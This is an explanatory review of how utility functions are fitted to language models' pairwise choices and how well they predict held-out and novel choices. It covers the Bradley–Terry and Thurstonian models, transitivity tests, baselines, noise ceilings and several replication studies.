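# Whether utility functions fitted to language model choices predict novel choices

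## How a utility function is fitted to a language model's choices

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome in a set, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Economists use utility functions to summarize people's past choices and predict future ones. In the past two years, researchers have also fitted them to the choices of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask a model thousands of short questions about which of two outcomes it prefers, calculate a number for each outcome from the answers, and then test how well the numbers predict other answers they had set aside.

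In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set the pattern that most later studies follow. They asked 23 models about 500 outcomes and found that a utility function fits the choices of larger models more closely. They concluded that value systems have emerged in these models, which is a much stronger claim than that the choices are predictable. Nobody can ask about every situation a model will face, so a few hundred numbers that predicted its choices in new situations would be useful in practice. They would be much less useful if they only reproduced the answers to one questionnaire.

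A language model "prefers" a kayak to a parrot here if it tends to pick the kayak when offered both. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) defines preferences as dispositions to choose, which leaves aside whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure.

### Preference and utility

Decision theorists write $x \succ y$ for "x is preferred to y" and $x \sim y$ for indifference. They usually start from two conditions. Completeness requires that for any two outcomes, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. If preferences over a finite set of outcomes meet both conditions, one can rank the outcomes from worst to best and give each a number $U(x)$ so that $U(x) > U(y)$ exactly when $x \succ y$. This utility is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters,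 so the scores 1, 2, 3 represent the same preferences as 1, 2, 300.

The classic argument for transitivity is the money pump, which Gustafsson (2022) sets out at book length. Someone who holds A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will swap A for C, then C for B, and then pay a small sum to swap B for A. They end up with the original item and less money, and the cycle can repeat.

Language models produce such cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked models which of two people a runaway car should kill. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete, so assigning each person a single utility cannot reproduce all three preferences.

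According to the *Decision Theory* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers hold that rationality does not require completeness, because a chooser may have no view about some pairs of options. Experiments on language models mostly hide this possibility because they use forced-choice questions, which allow only "A" or "B". *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that a forced choice reduces the strength of a preference, indifference and uncertainty to one answer.

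### Why the answers are frequencies

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random from them. Ask the same question ten times and the answers may be seven A's and three B's. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write the rule as

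$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where $P(i)$ is the probability of token $i$, $u_i$ is its logit, the sum runs over all tokens $j$ in the vocabulary, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Near zero temperature the highest-scoring token wins every time, and repetition reveals nothing about how close the runner-up came. At the common setting of 1.0 it reveals a good deal.

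This rule is mathematically equivalent to adding random noise from a particular distribution to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. Economists use the term "random utility model" for any model of choice in which each option has a fixed score plus random noise. A random utility model therefore exactly describes how a language model chooses its answer to a single question.

This correspondence is exact only for a single question. The logits are for the tokens "A" and "B" at the end of one prompt, which describes, for example, a kayak and a parrot. The architecture doesn't guarantee that the gap between those logits equals the kayak's utility minus the parrot's, or that the same kayak utility will work when the other option is a horse or a national carbon tax. Buchanan and Foster treat such regularities as restrictions to test, and anyone who fits one utility function to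 many questions assumes that they hold.

### From questions to counts

The researcher first writes the outcomes as short texts. Mazeika and colleagues use texts ranging from "You receive a kayak" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They present the model with two of these texts as observations about the state of the world, ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and instruct it to reply with one letter only.

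Each pair of outcomes goes to the model twice, once in each order, because many models lean toward one letter. When GPT-4o has no firm preference, it tends to answer "A" whichever outcome comes first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the habit as the models' way of expressing indifference, citing as evidence that utilities fitted to the averaged data predict held-out choices better. This evidence is weak, because averaging would also improve prediction if the lean had no connection to indifference, but averaging is sensible either way. Wang and colleagues instead randomize the order and estimate the lean toward one position as an extra term in the fit.

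Researchers then repeat the prompts, and Mazeika and colleagues ask most of them ten times at temperature 1.0. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) queries the model ten times on each of the 10,296 possible pairs of 144 scenarios, for a total of 102,960 calls. With an open-weight model, a researcher can skip the sampling and read the probabilities of the two answer letters directly, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does.

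Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so asking a model about every pair ten times would take more than a million questions. To ask fewer, Mazeika and colleagues first fit utilities to a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often. They then ask the model about new pairs whose fitted utilities are close together and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far, and refit. After several rounds, the fit is more accurate than one based on the same number of random questions. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses a similar scheme and covers its 500 items with 12,500 comparisons, about a tenth of the possible pairs.

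Before fitting, the researcher also sets some comparisons aside. The outcomes in these held-out pairs appear in the fitting data, but only in other pairings.

### The two formulas

The simpler of the two standard statistical models is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each outcome a single score, $\theta$, and sets the probability that the language model picks x over y at

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_x - \theta_y)}}$$

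where $\theta_x$ and $\theta_y$ are the scores of the two outcomes and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Put another way, the logarithm of the odds of choosing x over y equals the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Mazeika and colleagues use the Thurstonian model instead, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome $o$ as a fresh draw, at every comparison, from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_o$ and variance $\sigma_o^2$. The language model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw, which gives

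$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The mean corresponds to the Bradley–Terry score. The Thurstonian model also gives each outcome a variance. A larger variance makes the outcome's position on the scale less definite, which moves its predicted choice probabilities closer to 50%. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* fixes $\sigma$ at 1 for every item and fits only the means, so the denominator becomes $\sqrt{2}$. With equal variances, the Thurstonian and Bradley–Terry models differ only in the assumed shape of the noise and give very similar predictions.

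With either formula, a computer searches for the scores that make the recorded answers most probable, or that bring predicted frequencies as close as possible to observed ones. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, but changing the gaps between scores does. A fitted utility therefore contains more information than an ordinal one, which only ranks the outcomes. The extra information comes from the model's inconsistency. If a model picked the same winner every time in every pair, the data would determine the order of the outcomes but not their spacing, and the best-fitting gaps would grow without limit. A penalty on large scores, such as the one Wang and colleagues include, keeps the gaps finite.

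### A worked example

In this example, A, B and C are outcomes, not the two permitted answers. If a language model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and 7 to 3. The natural logarithms of these odds, 1.39 and 0.85, are the Bradley–Terry utility gaps. Setting C at zero puts B at 0.85 and A at about 2.2.

The scores also predict how the language model will choose between A and C, a pair it has not yet been asked about. A's score is 2.2 higher than C's, which means odds of about 9 to 1, so the language model should pick A about 90% of the time. The Thurstonian model with equal variances predicts 91%.

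Suppose the researcher now asks the model to choose between A and C, and A wins only 60% of the time. With ten answers this could be chance, although a true rate of 90% would produce six or fewer wins only about once in eighty tries, and the 80% and 70% would be imprecise estimates too. Several hundred answers per pair would rule out chance. The model would then prefer A less strongly over C than over B, even though it prefers B to C. No placement of the three options on one line with equal noise allows that.

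Under the general rule that Chawla and colleagues call strong stochastic transitivity, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is higher, here 80%. This rule depends on every outcome having the same noise, although they attribute it to all random utility models. Mazeika and colleagues' model lets the variances differ. If C's utility is very noisy, the predicted rate at which A beats C can fall toward 70%, but not below it. An observed rate of 60% therefore contradicts both the equal-noise model and Mazeika and colleagues' model.

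If a language model chooses A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, its majority choices consistently rank A first, B second and C third, but no set of Bradley–Terry utilities reproduces all three frequencies. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to them with equal weight predicts 67%, 57% and 73%. Each prediction is off by 13 percentage points, but the predicted winner is correct in every pair. Mazeika and colleagues measure accuracy by comparing predicted and actual winners, so this fit would get a perfect score.

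Chawla and colleagues take three possible explanations for a real 60% from social choice theory. The chooser may weigh different features in different pairs, the noise in the two utilities may be correlated, or the answers may come from a mixture of several orderings, each internally consistent. They favor the last explanation.

### Why prediction is the test

The first two comparisons could not test the scores, because two gaps between scores can reproduce any two frequencies. A researcher who stopped there would have had a perfect fit but no evidence about whether the three outcomes share a scale. The comparison of A with C was the first that could have contradicted the scores.

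AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes a well-known objection to talk of AI utilities. Whatever an agent does, some utility function rates the resulting history above every other, so any behavior is consistent with maximizing utility. The same is true of answers to preference questions, even if a program chooses them by flipping a coin. If each option is described in enough detail ("a kayak, offered as option A in the 312th question, against a parrot"), no option appears twice. A utility function that assigns 1 to every option the program picked and 0 to every option it refused then fits all of its answers. But this function only records past answers, so it doesn't help predict the answer to question 313.

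Any pattern of choices can be described as maximizing some utility function if the function can be defined over anything. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* replies that claims of coherence were always about utility over specific things. In preference experiments, these are short texts describing outcomes. Each outcome gets a single score. A kayak, for example, has the same score whether it is compared with a parrot, an apartment or a carbon tax, in either position and on every repetition. A Thurstonian model fitted to 500 outcomes has about a thousand adjustable numbers to account for as many as 124,750 choice frequencies, so it cannot fit most conceivable patterns of choice.

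A utility function with a thousand fitted values can still reflect chance patterns in the choices used to fit it, so it needs to be tested on held-out pairs. If a model chose by coin flip, utilities fitted to its past choices would predict new ones correctly only half the time. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) required each fit to predict 85% of held-out choices correctly before they used it, and all 28 fits passed. A fitted utility function is informative to the extent that it rules out choices not yet observed, and how much it rules out depends on how different those choices are from the ones used to fit it. Whether successful prediction would also show that a model has goals is a separate question.

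### "Stated" and "revealed" preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people actually choose. Papers on language models use both terms but disagree on how to distinguish them. Mazeika and colleagues say their A-or-B questions elicit stated preferences, but their appendix on robustness calls the results "revealed preferences". Buchanan and Foster call a model's one-token pick between two hypothetical investment portfolios a revealed preference. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), stated preferences are the principles a model gives in reply to abstract prompts, and revealed preferences are its decisions in concrete scenarios. *Mind the Gap* follows that usage.

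Wang and colleagues reserve the term "revealed" for choices that the model has to carry out. They argue that a model told it controls the switch in front of a runaway trolley is still answering a hypothetical question. In their experiments, the model names one of two tasks on the first line of its reply and must then do that task.

A sentence such as "stated preferences predict revealed preferences" can therefore describe quite different experiments. Three terms help distinguish them. An abstract choice is a model's answer when someone asks directly which of two outcomes or values it prefers, without describing a situation. A choice in a described situation is its pick between courses of action in a written scenario, such as the trolley case. An action is what the model does in a task, such as the essay it writes, the advice it gives, or the move it makes in a game. Wang and colleagues' design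 combines an abstract choice with an action, since the model answers an A-or-B question and then has to do the work that follows from its answer, which can mean alphabetizing up to 160 words or converting up to 160 temperatures.

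## What counts as a novel choice

A claim that fitted utilities "predict a model's choices" may mean that they predict its answer to a repeated question or how it handles a town's money. Studies use six kinds of test, and each succeeds only if something different stays constant. The tests, ordered roughly from closest to the fitting data to farthest, are a repeat of a known question, a held-out pair, an unseen outcome, a new wording or answer format, a described situation, and an action with consequences.

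### One preference, six tests

The least novel test repeats a question the model has already answered. For example, a model that has answered questions about 500 outcomes may have chosen "A town restores its wetland" over "A town builds a stadium" nine times out of ten. If a researcher asks it to choose between them again, that frequency serves as the prediction, so the test needs no utilities. The prediction succeeds as long as the model and its settings stay the same. Researchers can include repeats without noticing. If they collect ten answers per pair, fit utilities to eight and test on the other two, every test question is a repeat. Chawla and colleagues avoid this by dividing the pairs into five groups and holding out all the answers to a pair together.

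Suppose the researcher never asked about the wetland and the stadium together, but asked the model to compare each with a library, a bus line and a few dozen other outcomes. The wetland and the stadium are then a held-out pair. The fitted scores predict the model's choice between them correctly if each outcome keeps the same place on the scale whatever it is compared with.

"A town replants its oak wood" appears in none of the questions, so it is an unseen outcome. To predict that the model will also choose it over the stadium, the researcher has to guess what made the model pick the wetland, perhaps the benefit to wildlife. For the prediction to hold, the model also has to respond to that feature in the same way in a new text.

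A choice can be novel because the wording or answer format is new, even if the outcomes are the same. The researcher might ask in French, request a rating from 0 to 10, or allow "no preference" as an answer. For the fitted utilities to predict these choices, the outcomes must keep the same order, but the spacing between them may change because a different format can make the answers more or less noisy.

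In a described situation, the model might advise a mayor who can spend a grant on either a stadium or a wetland and has promised to respect a local vote, which the stadium won. If the model recommends the stadium, it may still rank the wetland higher but give more weight to the promise. The prediction succeeds only if the model's preference between the two outcomes still determines its choice when promises, roles and probabilities are involved. In an Alignment Forum post about an early project on language models' values, a researcher named Tim points out that the Bradley–Terry model assumes preferences don't depend on context, and warns that this may be false of language models.

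Finally, the model might keep the town's accounts and send the grant money itself, or write the funding applications for both projects. The prediction then holds only if whatever made the model answer "wetland" also affects which payment it sends or how good an application it writes. Zhou and Ackerman ran a test of this kind, in which they told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay won a competition. Other models judged the essays without knowing what the sponsor would fund. The sponsor was fictional, so the prediction also depended on the models taking the promised funding seriously.

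The order of the six tests is only rough, since a rephrased question about familiar outcomes can be easier to predict than a familiar question about a strange new outcome. Tests can also be combined. For example, a story about an unseen outcome changes both the format and the outcome, so if the prediction fails, it is unclear which change was responsible.

Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, makes a coarser distinction between ordinary out-of-sample tests, which use new cases from the same distribution as the fitting data, and tests of out-of-domain generalization, which use cases from a different distribution. Repeats and randomly chosen held-out pairs are out-of-sample tests, while new wordings, situations and actions test out-of-domain generalization. An unseen outcome can fall under either, depending on whether it comes from the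 same pool as the outcomes used in fitting.

### Held-out pairs mainly test transitivity

The wetland and the stadium get their scores from comparisons with the library and other outcomes, so using those scores to predict the choice between the two assumes transitivity. A model passes this test if its choices follow a consistent order, whatever that order is, and fails if they contain many cycles.

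Suppose a program always picks the outcome whose description comes first in the alphabet. Its choices are transitive, and utilities fitted to enough of them would predict nearly every held-out pair. Answers to factual questions can also follow a consistent ordering. Chawla and colleagues asked models which of two US cities has the larger population, and fitted scores to the answers with the method they used for jokes and moral dilemmas. A single ordering was enough to fit some models' answers, but this doesn't mean that those models prefer New York to Denver.

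High held-out accuracy is still informative because, with more than a few outcomes, most possible patterns of choice are not transitive. Three outcomes form three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns. Six of them are transitive, so a program that flips a coin for each pair has a 75% chance of producing a transitive pattern. With five outcomes the chance is 12%, and with ten it is about one in ten million. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed measuring how restrictive a theory is in this way, by the fraction of possible datasets it can fit perfectly.

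With 500 outcomes, the Thurstonian model has 1,000 parameters to account for 124,750 choice frequencies, or about 125 frequencies per parameter. It has even less freedom in predicting winners, because it always predicts the outcome with the higher mean, regardless of the variances. Listing the winner of every pair takes 124,750 bits. If the choices are consistent, a ranking of the outcomes gives the same winners in about 3,800 bits, which is smaller by a factor of 33.

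The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how flexible a theory is. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) compares two theories of choice between gambles. Each has two free parameters, but one can fit a much wider range of patterns. When Cueva simulated choices from the stricter theory, standard criteria that penalize the number of parameters identified it only 48% of the time. Cross-validation, which scores predictions on held-out data, identified it 68% of the time, and a criterion that measures flexibility directly identified it 99% of the time. Each simulated dataset covered only 50 gambles, so the problem should be milder with thousands of pairs. Still, the result is a reason not to choose between rival utility models based on a small difference in held-out accuracy.

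However well the utilities compress the data, they only fill gaps between known items. All 124,750 predictions are about the same 500 texts.

### Why an unseen outcome has no utility yet

The utility function has one free number, the utility, for each outcome. If the researcher adds the oak wood as outcome 501, no answer in the data involves it. Setting its utility to −3 or to 5 fits the old choices equally well, so the fitted utilities can't predict whether the model would pick the oak wood over the stadium. A penalty on large utilities would set the oak wood's to zero, near the middle of the scale, but it would do the same for any other new outcome, such as "An asteroid destroys the town".

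Predictions become possible once the utility depends on features of the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues make it depend on quantity. For outcomes that consist of $N$ units of some good $X$, they fit the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

where $a_X$ and $b_X$ are two numbers estimated for each good. If restoring 10 acres of wetland has a utility of 1.0 and restoring 100 acres has 1.8, each tenfold increase adds 0.8, and the curve predicts 2.6 for 1,000 acres even if no question ever mentioned that amount. Wang and colleagues use labels instead. They had models rate questions on 15 features, such as how helpful an answer could be, and estimated how much each feature adds to or subtracts from a question's score. A third approach is to train a linear probe, a simple formula that reads a utility off the model's internal activations as it processes the text.

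Unseen outcomes vary in how much they resemble the ones used for fitting. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tests a probe on new tasks from topics in its training data, and also on topics the researchers left out of training, one at a time, for 14 topics. A probe trained on hundreds of coding tasks may do well on another coding task but badly on a poetry task if its training data had no poetry.

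Every such prediction tests the utilities and the chosen features together. If it fails, the model may still have stable preferences that depend on something nobody measured. Even if it succeeds, the chosen features may only be correlated with the ones that matter. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), which examines choices among items such as names and numbers, ranks the items at random to see how much features appear to matter by chance. A real preference for a feature should have a stronger effect than that.

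### How an accuracy figure can mislead

Suppose 80% of the held-out pairs are lopsided, like \$500,000 against \$10, and the fit predicts 99% of them correctly. On the other 20%, where the fitted scores are nearly equal, its predictions are no better than coin flips. Overall accuracy is

$$0.80 \times 0.99 + 0.20 \times 0.50 = 0.892$$

or about 89%, although the fit is useless for close calls. If only half of the pairs were lopsided, the same fit would score under 75%. An improved fit that got 70% of the close calls right would raise the 89% to just 93%. The difference looks small, but close calls are where a prediction is most useful, since almost anyone could guess the rest.

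Three of the four sets of outcomes in Zhou and Ackerman's study combine a group with a number, as in 60 giant pandas saved from dying. Within each group, the fitted utilities almost always rise with the number, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. A held-out pair that sets 60 pandas against one panda is therefore very easy to predict and provides no evidence about how the model ranks pandas against giraffes. Tim tested value rankings on twenty pairs of values in longer conversations, but chose pairs for which the rankings predicted strong preferences, so that test also mostly leaves out close calls.

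The mix of easy and hard pairs also depends on how the researcher picks them. Mazeika and colleagues' adaptive procedure selects pairs with similar utilities. If a researcher took the test pairs from that selection and only 30% of them were lopsided, the fit in the example would score about 65%. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by setting aside 5% of all pairs at the start and choosing adaptively only among the rest. An optional last step in Mazeika and colleagues' procedure could instead inflate the accuracy. It adds the fit's confident predictions to the data as if they were answers, then refits. If any of these pairs ended up in the test set, the fit would be graded against its own predictions.

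Choosing pairs adaptively can also distort the scores. Exam researchers found this when ranking students' essays by comparing them in pairs. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that matching similar essays inflates the usual measure of reliability, which can exceed 0.8 even when the judgments are random. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, found that adaptive matching can bias the scores substantially, and that only one of the four statistical penalties they compared was effective against it. If the bias pushes scores too far apart, the predicted frequencies become too extreme, but the predicted winners change only if the order of the scores does. Testing on randomly drawn held-out pairs gives some protection, because accuracy on them would be about 50% if the judgments were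 random, whatever the reliability figure.

Because Mazeika and colleagues reduce each frequency to a hard label for the more frequent choice, a prediction of 55% counts as correct whether the model picked that outcome 55% of the time or every time. Hard labels can also be wrong. If a model's true rate of picking the wetland over the stadium is 60%, ten answers will show a majority for the stadium about 17% of the time and a tie another 20%, so even a perfect fit will lose accuracy on such pairs. Zhou and Ackerman ask their questions at temperature zero, which makes the model give its most likely answer and removes the frequencies before any scoring. Chawla and colleagues instead score the squared difference between predicted and observed frequencies, so a prediction of 55% is penalized heavily when the observed frequency is 95%.

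Repeated answers can also make a test look larger than it is. Asking about 500 pairs twenty times each produces 10,000 answers, but they cover only 500 pairs. For this reason, *Bouba Beats Kiki* counts only unique pairs in its sample size.

### Baselines for a fair test

An accuracy of 89% is hard to interpret without knowing how well other methods do on the same questions, so a good test needs five comparisons.

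The simplest baseline is chance, which gives 50% accuracy when there are two options. Comparing a fit with chance helps avoid mistaking luck for structure in the choices. Getting 60% of 50 pairs right is very weak evidence that a fit predicts choices, because coin flips do at least that well about one time in ten.

Always predicting the most common answer is a tougher baseline when answers are unbalanced. If a model answers "A" 70% of the time and each pair appears in only one order, always predicting "A" scores 70%. Asking about each pair in both orders brings that score back to 50%, but actions often can't be balanced this way. If a model refuses 90% of the requests in a set, always predicting refusal is 90% accurate. Using this baseline prevents researchers from attributing a habit to preferences.

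The noise ceiling is the best accuracy that any method could reach, given that the model doesn't always answer the same question in the same way. A researcher can estimate it by asking each test question many times and recording the most common answer in a lookup table. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) combines the ceiling with a naive baseline into one measure, which Liang writes as

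$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

where each $E$ is an error rate: that of a naive rule such as guessing, that of the theory under test (here, the fitted utilities), and that of the lookup table.

The 89% accuracy in the example corresponds to an error rate of 10.8%, and how to interpret it depends on the ceiling. If the model chooses at random on the close calls, the lookup table also scores 89%, completeness is 100%, and the errors are no evidence that the fit has missed any preferences. If repeated questions instead show that the model gives the same answer 99% of the time on every pair, including those that looked close on the fitted scale, the ceiling is 99% and completeness is 80%. In that case, the fit has failed to capture the model's firm preferences on a fifth of the pairs.

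Predicting a model's choices with utilities fitted to a different model shows how much of the accuracy is specific to the first. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another, and Wang and colleagues report a typical rank correlation of 0.79 between two models' preferences over types of question. If another model's utilities predict 85% of a model's choices and its own predict 89%, only four percentage points are evidence about that model in particular. The rest reflects what the models have in common, perhaps because they learned from much the same text. This baseline undermines claims that a model has distinctive values, but it doesn't show that the model has no preferences, since models can share preferences.

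The last comparison is with a direct predictor, which predicts the answer from the text of the two options without assuming any utility. For the outcomes about saving pandas and giraffes, the rule "pick the larger number" might predict many of the choices. If a direct predictor is as accurate as the fitted utilities, the utilities' accuracy is not evidence that the model uses a scale of values when it answers.

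A predictor that doesn't use utilities is harder to build than it sounds, because any predictor that scores each text and picks the higher score is itself a utility function. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* compares its probe with a formula based on a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The researchers trained this formula on the same utilities as the probe, and they acknowledge that it may have picked up some evaluative structure. A predictor without utilities has to consider both options together, which would also let it predict cycles.

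Utilities may predict choices further from the fitting data better than a direct predictor does, even if the direct predictor is more accurate on held-out pairs. Liang describes research on human choices between gambles in which flexible algorithms predicted better than economic models within a domain but worse in another. The economic models had the advantage when the new domain involved different gambles. A comparison on held-out pairs alone can't show whether utilities have the same advantage for language models.

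## How well fitted utilities predict held-out pairs

Mazeika and colleagues published a version of *Utility Engineering* at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. In that version, utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices correctly predict the preferred option in 92.0% of held-out pairs. Utilities fitted to a program that answers "A" or "B" at random were 50.3% accurate. Across the paper's 23 models, accuracy has a correlation of 0.76 with the score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge used to measure capability.

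They also drew random sets of three outcomes and looked for preference cycles. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle is below 1%, whereas coin flips would produce one in 25% of triples. Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so a rate of 1% would still mean roughly 200,000 cycles. For GPT-4o, the logarithm of the cycle probability is −1.61, compared with −0.484 for the random program. In base 10 these are about 2.5% and 33%. (Natural logarithms would put the random program at 62%, much too high for coin flips.)

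By default, the procedure fits utilities to about $2N\log_2 N$ pairs for $N$ outcomes, with 20 answers to each pair. For 500 outcomes, that is about 9,000 pairs, or 7% of the total. The description of the adaptive selection doesn't cover how the researchers drew the test pairs. If the test pairs came from the same selection, 92% is an impressive score. If they were a random sample of all pairs, many of them were probably easy.

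### Which pairs the fit gets wrong

Together, the accuracy and the cycle rate suggest that the misses are not spread evenly over the scale. If a language model's choices followed a ranking except on a share $q$ of pairs, scattered evenly over the scale, the share of triples that form a cycle would be $q(1-q)$. With 8% of pairs going against the ranking, 7.4% of triples would form a cycle, about three times the rate for GPT-4o.

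Upsets between near neighbors would explain the difference. If a model picks the lower-ranked of two outcomes, the upset creates a cycle only with outcomes ranked between them, and near neighbors have few of those. Some of the misses may not be upsets, because utilities estimated from 7% of the pairs will slightly misplace some outcomes.

The same pattern is stronger in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, which covers GPT-5.1 and 144 teaching scenarios. The fitted utilities agree with the majority choice in 92.79% of pairs, and only 0.22% of sampled triples form a cycle. If the misses were spread evenly across pairs, 6.7% of triples would form one. The 92.79% seems to measure fit rather than prediction, since the analysis fits and scores the same 10,296 pairs. But the fit has only 288 adjustable numbers, so accuracy on held-out pairs should be similar. In both studies, the fitted utilities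 seem reliable when the model clearly favors one option and seem to miss mostly when its choices are nearly evenly split.

### Why accuracy rises with scale

Larger models are also more decisive, which may explain part of the rise in accuracy. GPT-4o gives its more common answer 90.3% of the time, averaged over pairs. When a model has no preference between two outcomes, chance determines which answer gets the majority, so a fitted utility function can't predict it.

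Suppose a smaller and a larger model follow their rankings equally well, so that a fitted utility function predicts 98% of the pairs on which each has a preference and half of the pairs on which it has none. If the smaller model has no preference on 40% of pairs, the fit's overall accuracy is 79%. If the larger model has no preference on 10%, it is 93%. The larger model looks much more coherent, but only because it is indifferent less often.

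Mazeika and colleagues count decisiveness as a sign of completeness, so they consider this part of the finding. But the rise in confidence and the rise in accuracy are partly the same observation. Estimating a noise ceiling for each model would separate them. Decisiveness can't explain all of the accuracy, because a model that chose firmly but arbitrarily would score about 50%.

The reported baseline for held-out accuracy is chance, and each question is asked in both orders so that a predictor can't succeed by always guessing the more common letter. Another experiment gives a rough idea of how well a different chooser's preferences would predict a model's choices. Llama 3.3 70B played panels of six US citizens and voted on pairs of outcomes. Before being trained to imitate the panels, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority vote on 73.2% of 2,550 test questions. The outcomes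 and models differ from those in the main test, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a good part of the gap between 50% and 92% may come from preferences that many models share. Because models' utilities grow more alike with scale, a baseline that used another model's preferences would be hardest to beat for the models with the highest accuracy.

### A replication with 28 fits

Zhou and Ackerman repeated the procedure with seven newer models because they needed a ranking from each one for an experiment on writing quality. They fitted utilities separately in four domains: people of different religions saved from dying, animals saved, people of different countries saved, and political policies. Each domain has 136 to 168 outcomes. They set aside a random 5% of the pairs in each domain, or 459 to 701 pairs.

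Mean accuracy over the 28 fits is 94.4%. Accuracy ranges from 88.9% (DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.5 9B on policies) to 100% (MiMo V2.5 Pro on religions). With this many test pairs, sampling error is about one percentage point per fit.

Averaged over the four domains, held-out accuracy is between 93.4% and 95.6% for all seven models. Qwen3.5 9B scores 93.6%, about the same as the far larger DeepSeek V3.2. Seven models are too few to overturn the trend of accuracy rising with model size, but they show that high held-out accuracy no longer requires a very large model, at least within a single domain.

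Accuracy varies more across domains than across models. Mean accuracy is 98.6% on religions, 93.7% on animals, 93.4% on countries and 92.1% on policies. On religions, each model's three highest-ranked outcomes all save 1,000 people and its three lowest all save one. Countries show the same pattern, with 60 people and one. A rule that always picks the larger number might predict choices on religions nearly as well as the fitted utilities do.

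That rule would do worse on animals. Qwen3.6 Plus ranks saving one human above saving 60 of any other animal, and saving 60 cockroaches is among its three lowest-ranked outcomes. Policies involve no head counts, so the 92.1% for policies is the most informative of the four figures, but a rough idea of the models' politics might predict many of those choices too. Five of the seven models rank a nationwide ban on abortion last out of 136 policies, so one model's policy utilities would probably predict another's choices well.

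Zhou and Ackerman compare these accuracies with a fixed threshold of 85% instead of a rival predictor. But their design makes the noise ceiling easier to guess, because at temperature zero a lookup table would be close to 100% accurate, except on pairs where the answer depends on the order of the options. With a naive baseline of 50% and a ceiling of 100%, completeness is about 89%. Most of the remaining misses are therefore pairs where the model's answers depart from the fitted ranking, or where the fit puts an outcome slightly too high or too low.

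### Does one ranking explain the frequencies?

All of these figures measure whether a fit predicts the right winner. Chawla and colleagues ran a harder test of whether a single ranking can also explain how often each option wins. They used seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters and four sets of 50 items. Two sets concern judgments (which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should kill), and two concern facts (which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life). They asked about all 1,225 pairs in each set, with four versions of the instructions, both orders of the options, and random letters as labels.

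Their test relies on strong stochastic transitivity, the rule from the worked example with choice rates of 80%, 70% and 60%. If $p_{ij}$ is the rate at which a language model picks item $i$ over item $j$, the rule is

$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk}) \quad \text{whenever } p_{ij} \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } p_{jk} \ge \tfrac12$$

The rule follows because the gap between $i$ and $k$ on the scale is the sum of the other two gaps. If every item has the same amount of noise, the wider gap must produce the more lopsided choice.

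GPT-OSS 20B's cycle of athlete, executive and old woman violates even the weak form of the rule, which requires only that $p_{ik}$ be at least one half. The rates in the worked example violate only the strong form, by 20 percentage points.

Chawla and colleagues average the size of such shortfalls over all triples, counting zero where the rule holds. Even data from a single noisy ranking will show some shortfall by chance, so they estimate how much to expect. They first compute each item's Borda count, which is its average win rate against all the others. They then fit a curve that predicts the choice rate in each pair from the difference between the two Borda counts. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls, so the test doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry or Thurstonian formula. Finally, they simulate 1,000 datasets from the curve and compare the average shortfall in each with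 that in the real data.

The observed shortfall is larger than chance would produce in nearly all combinations of model and item set. It remains significant when tested separately within each of the eight combinations of instruction and option order. The separate tests are needed because pooling answers from different conditions can create violations that exist in none of them.

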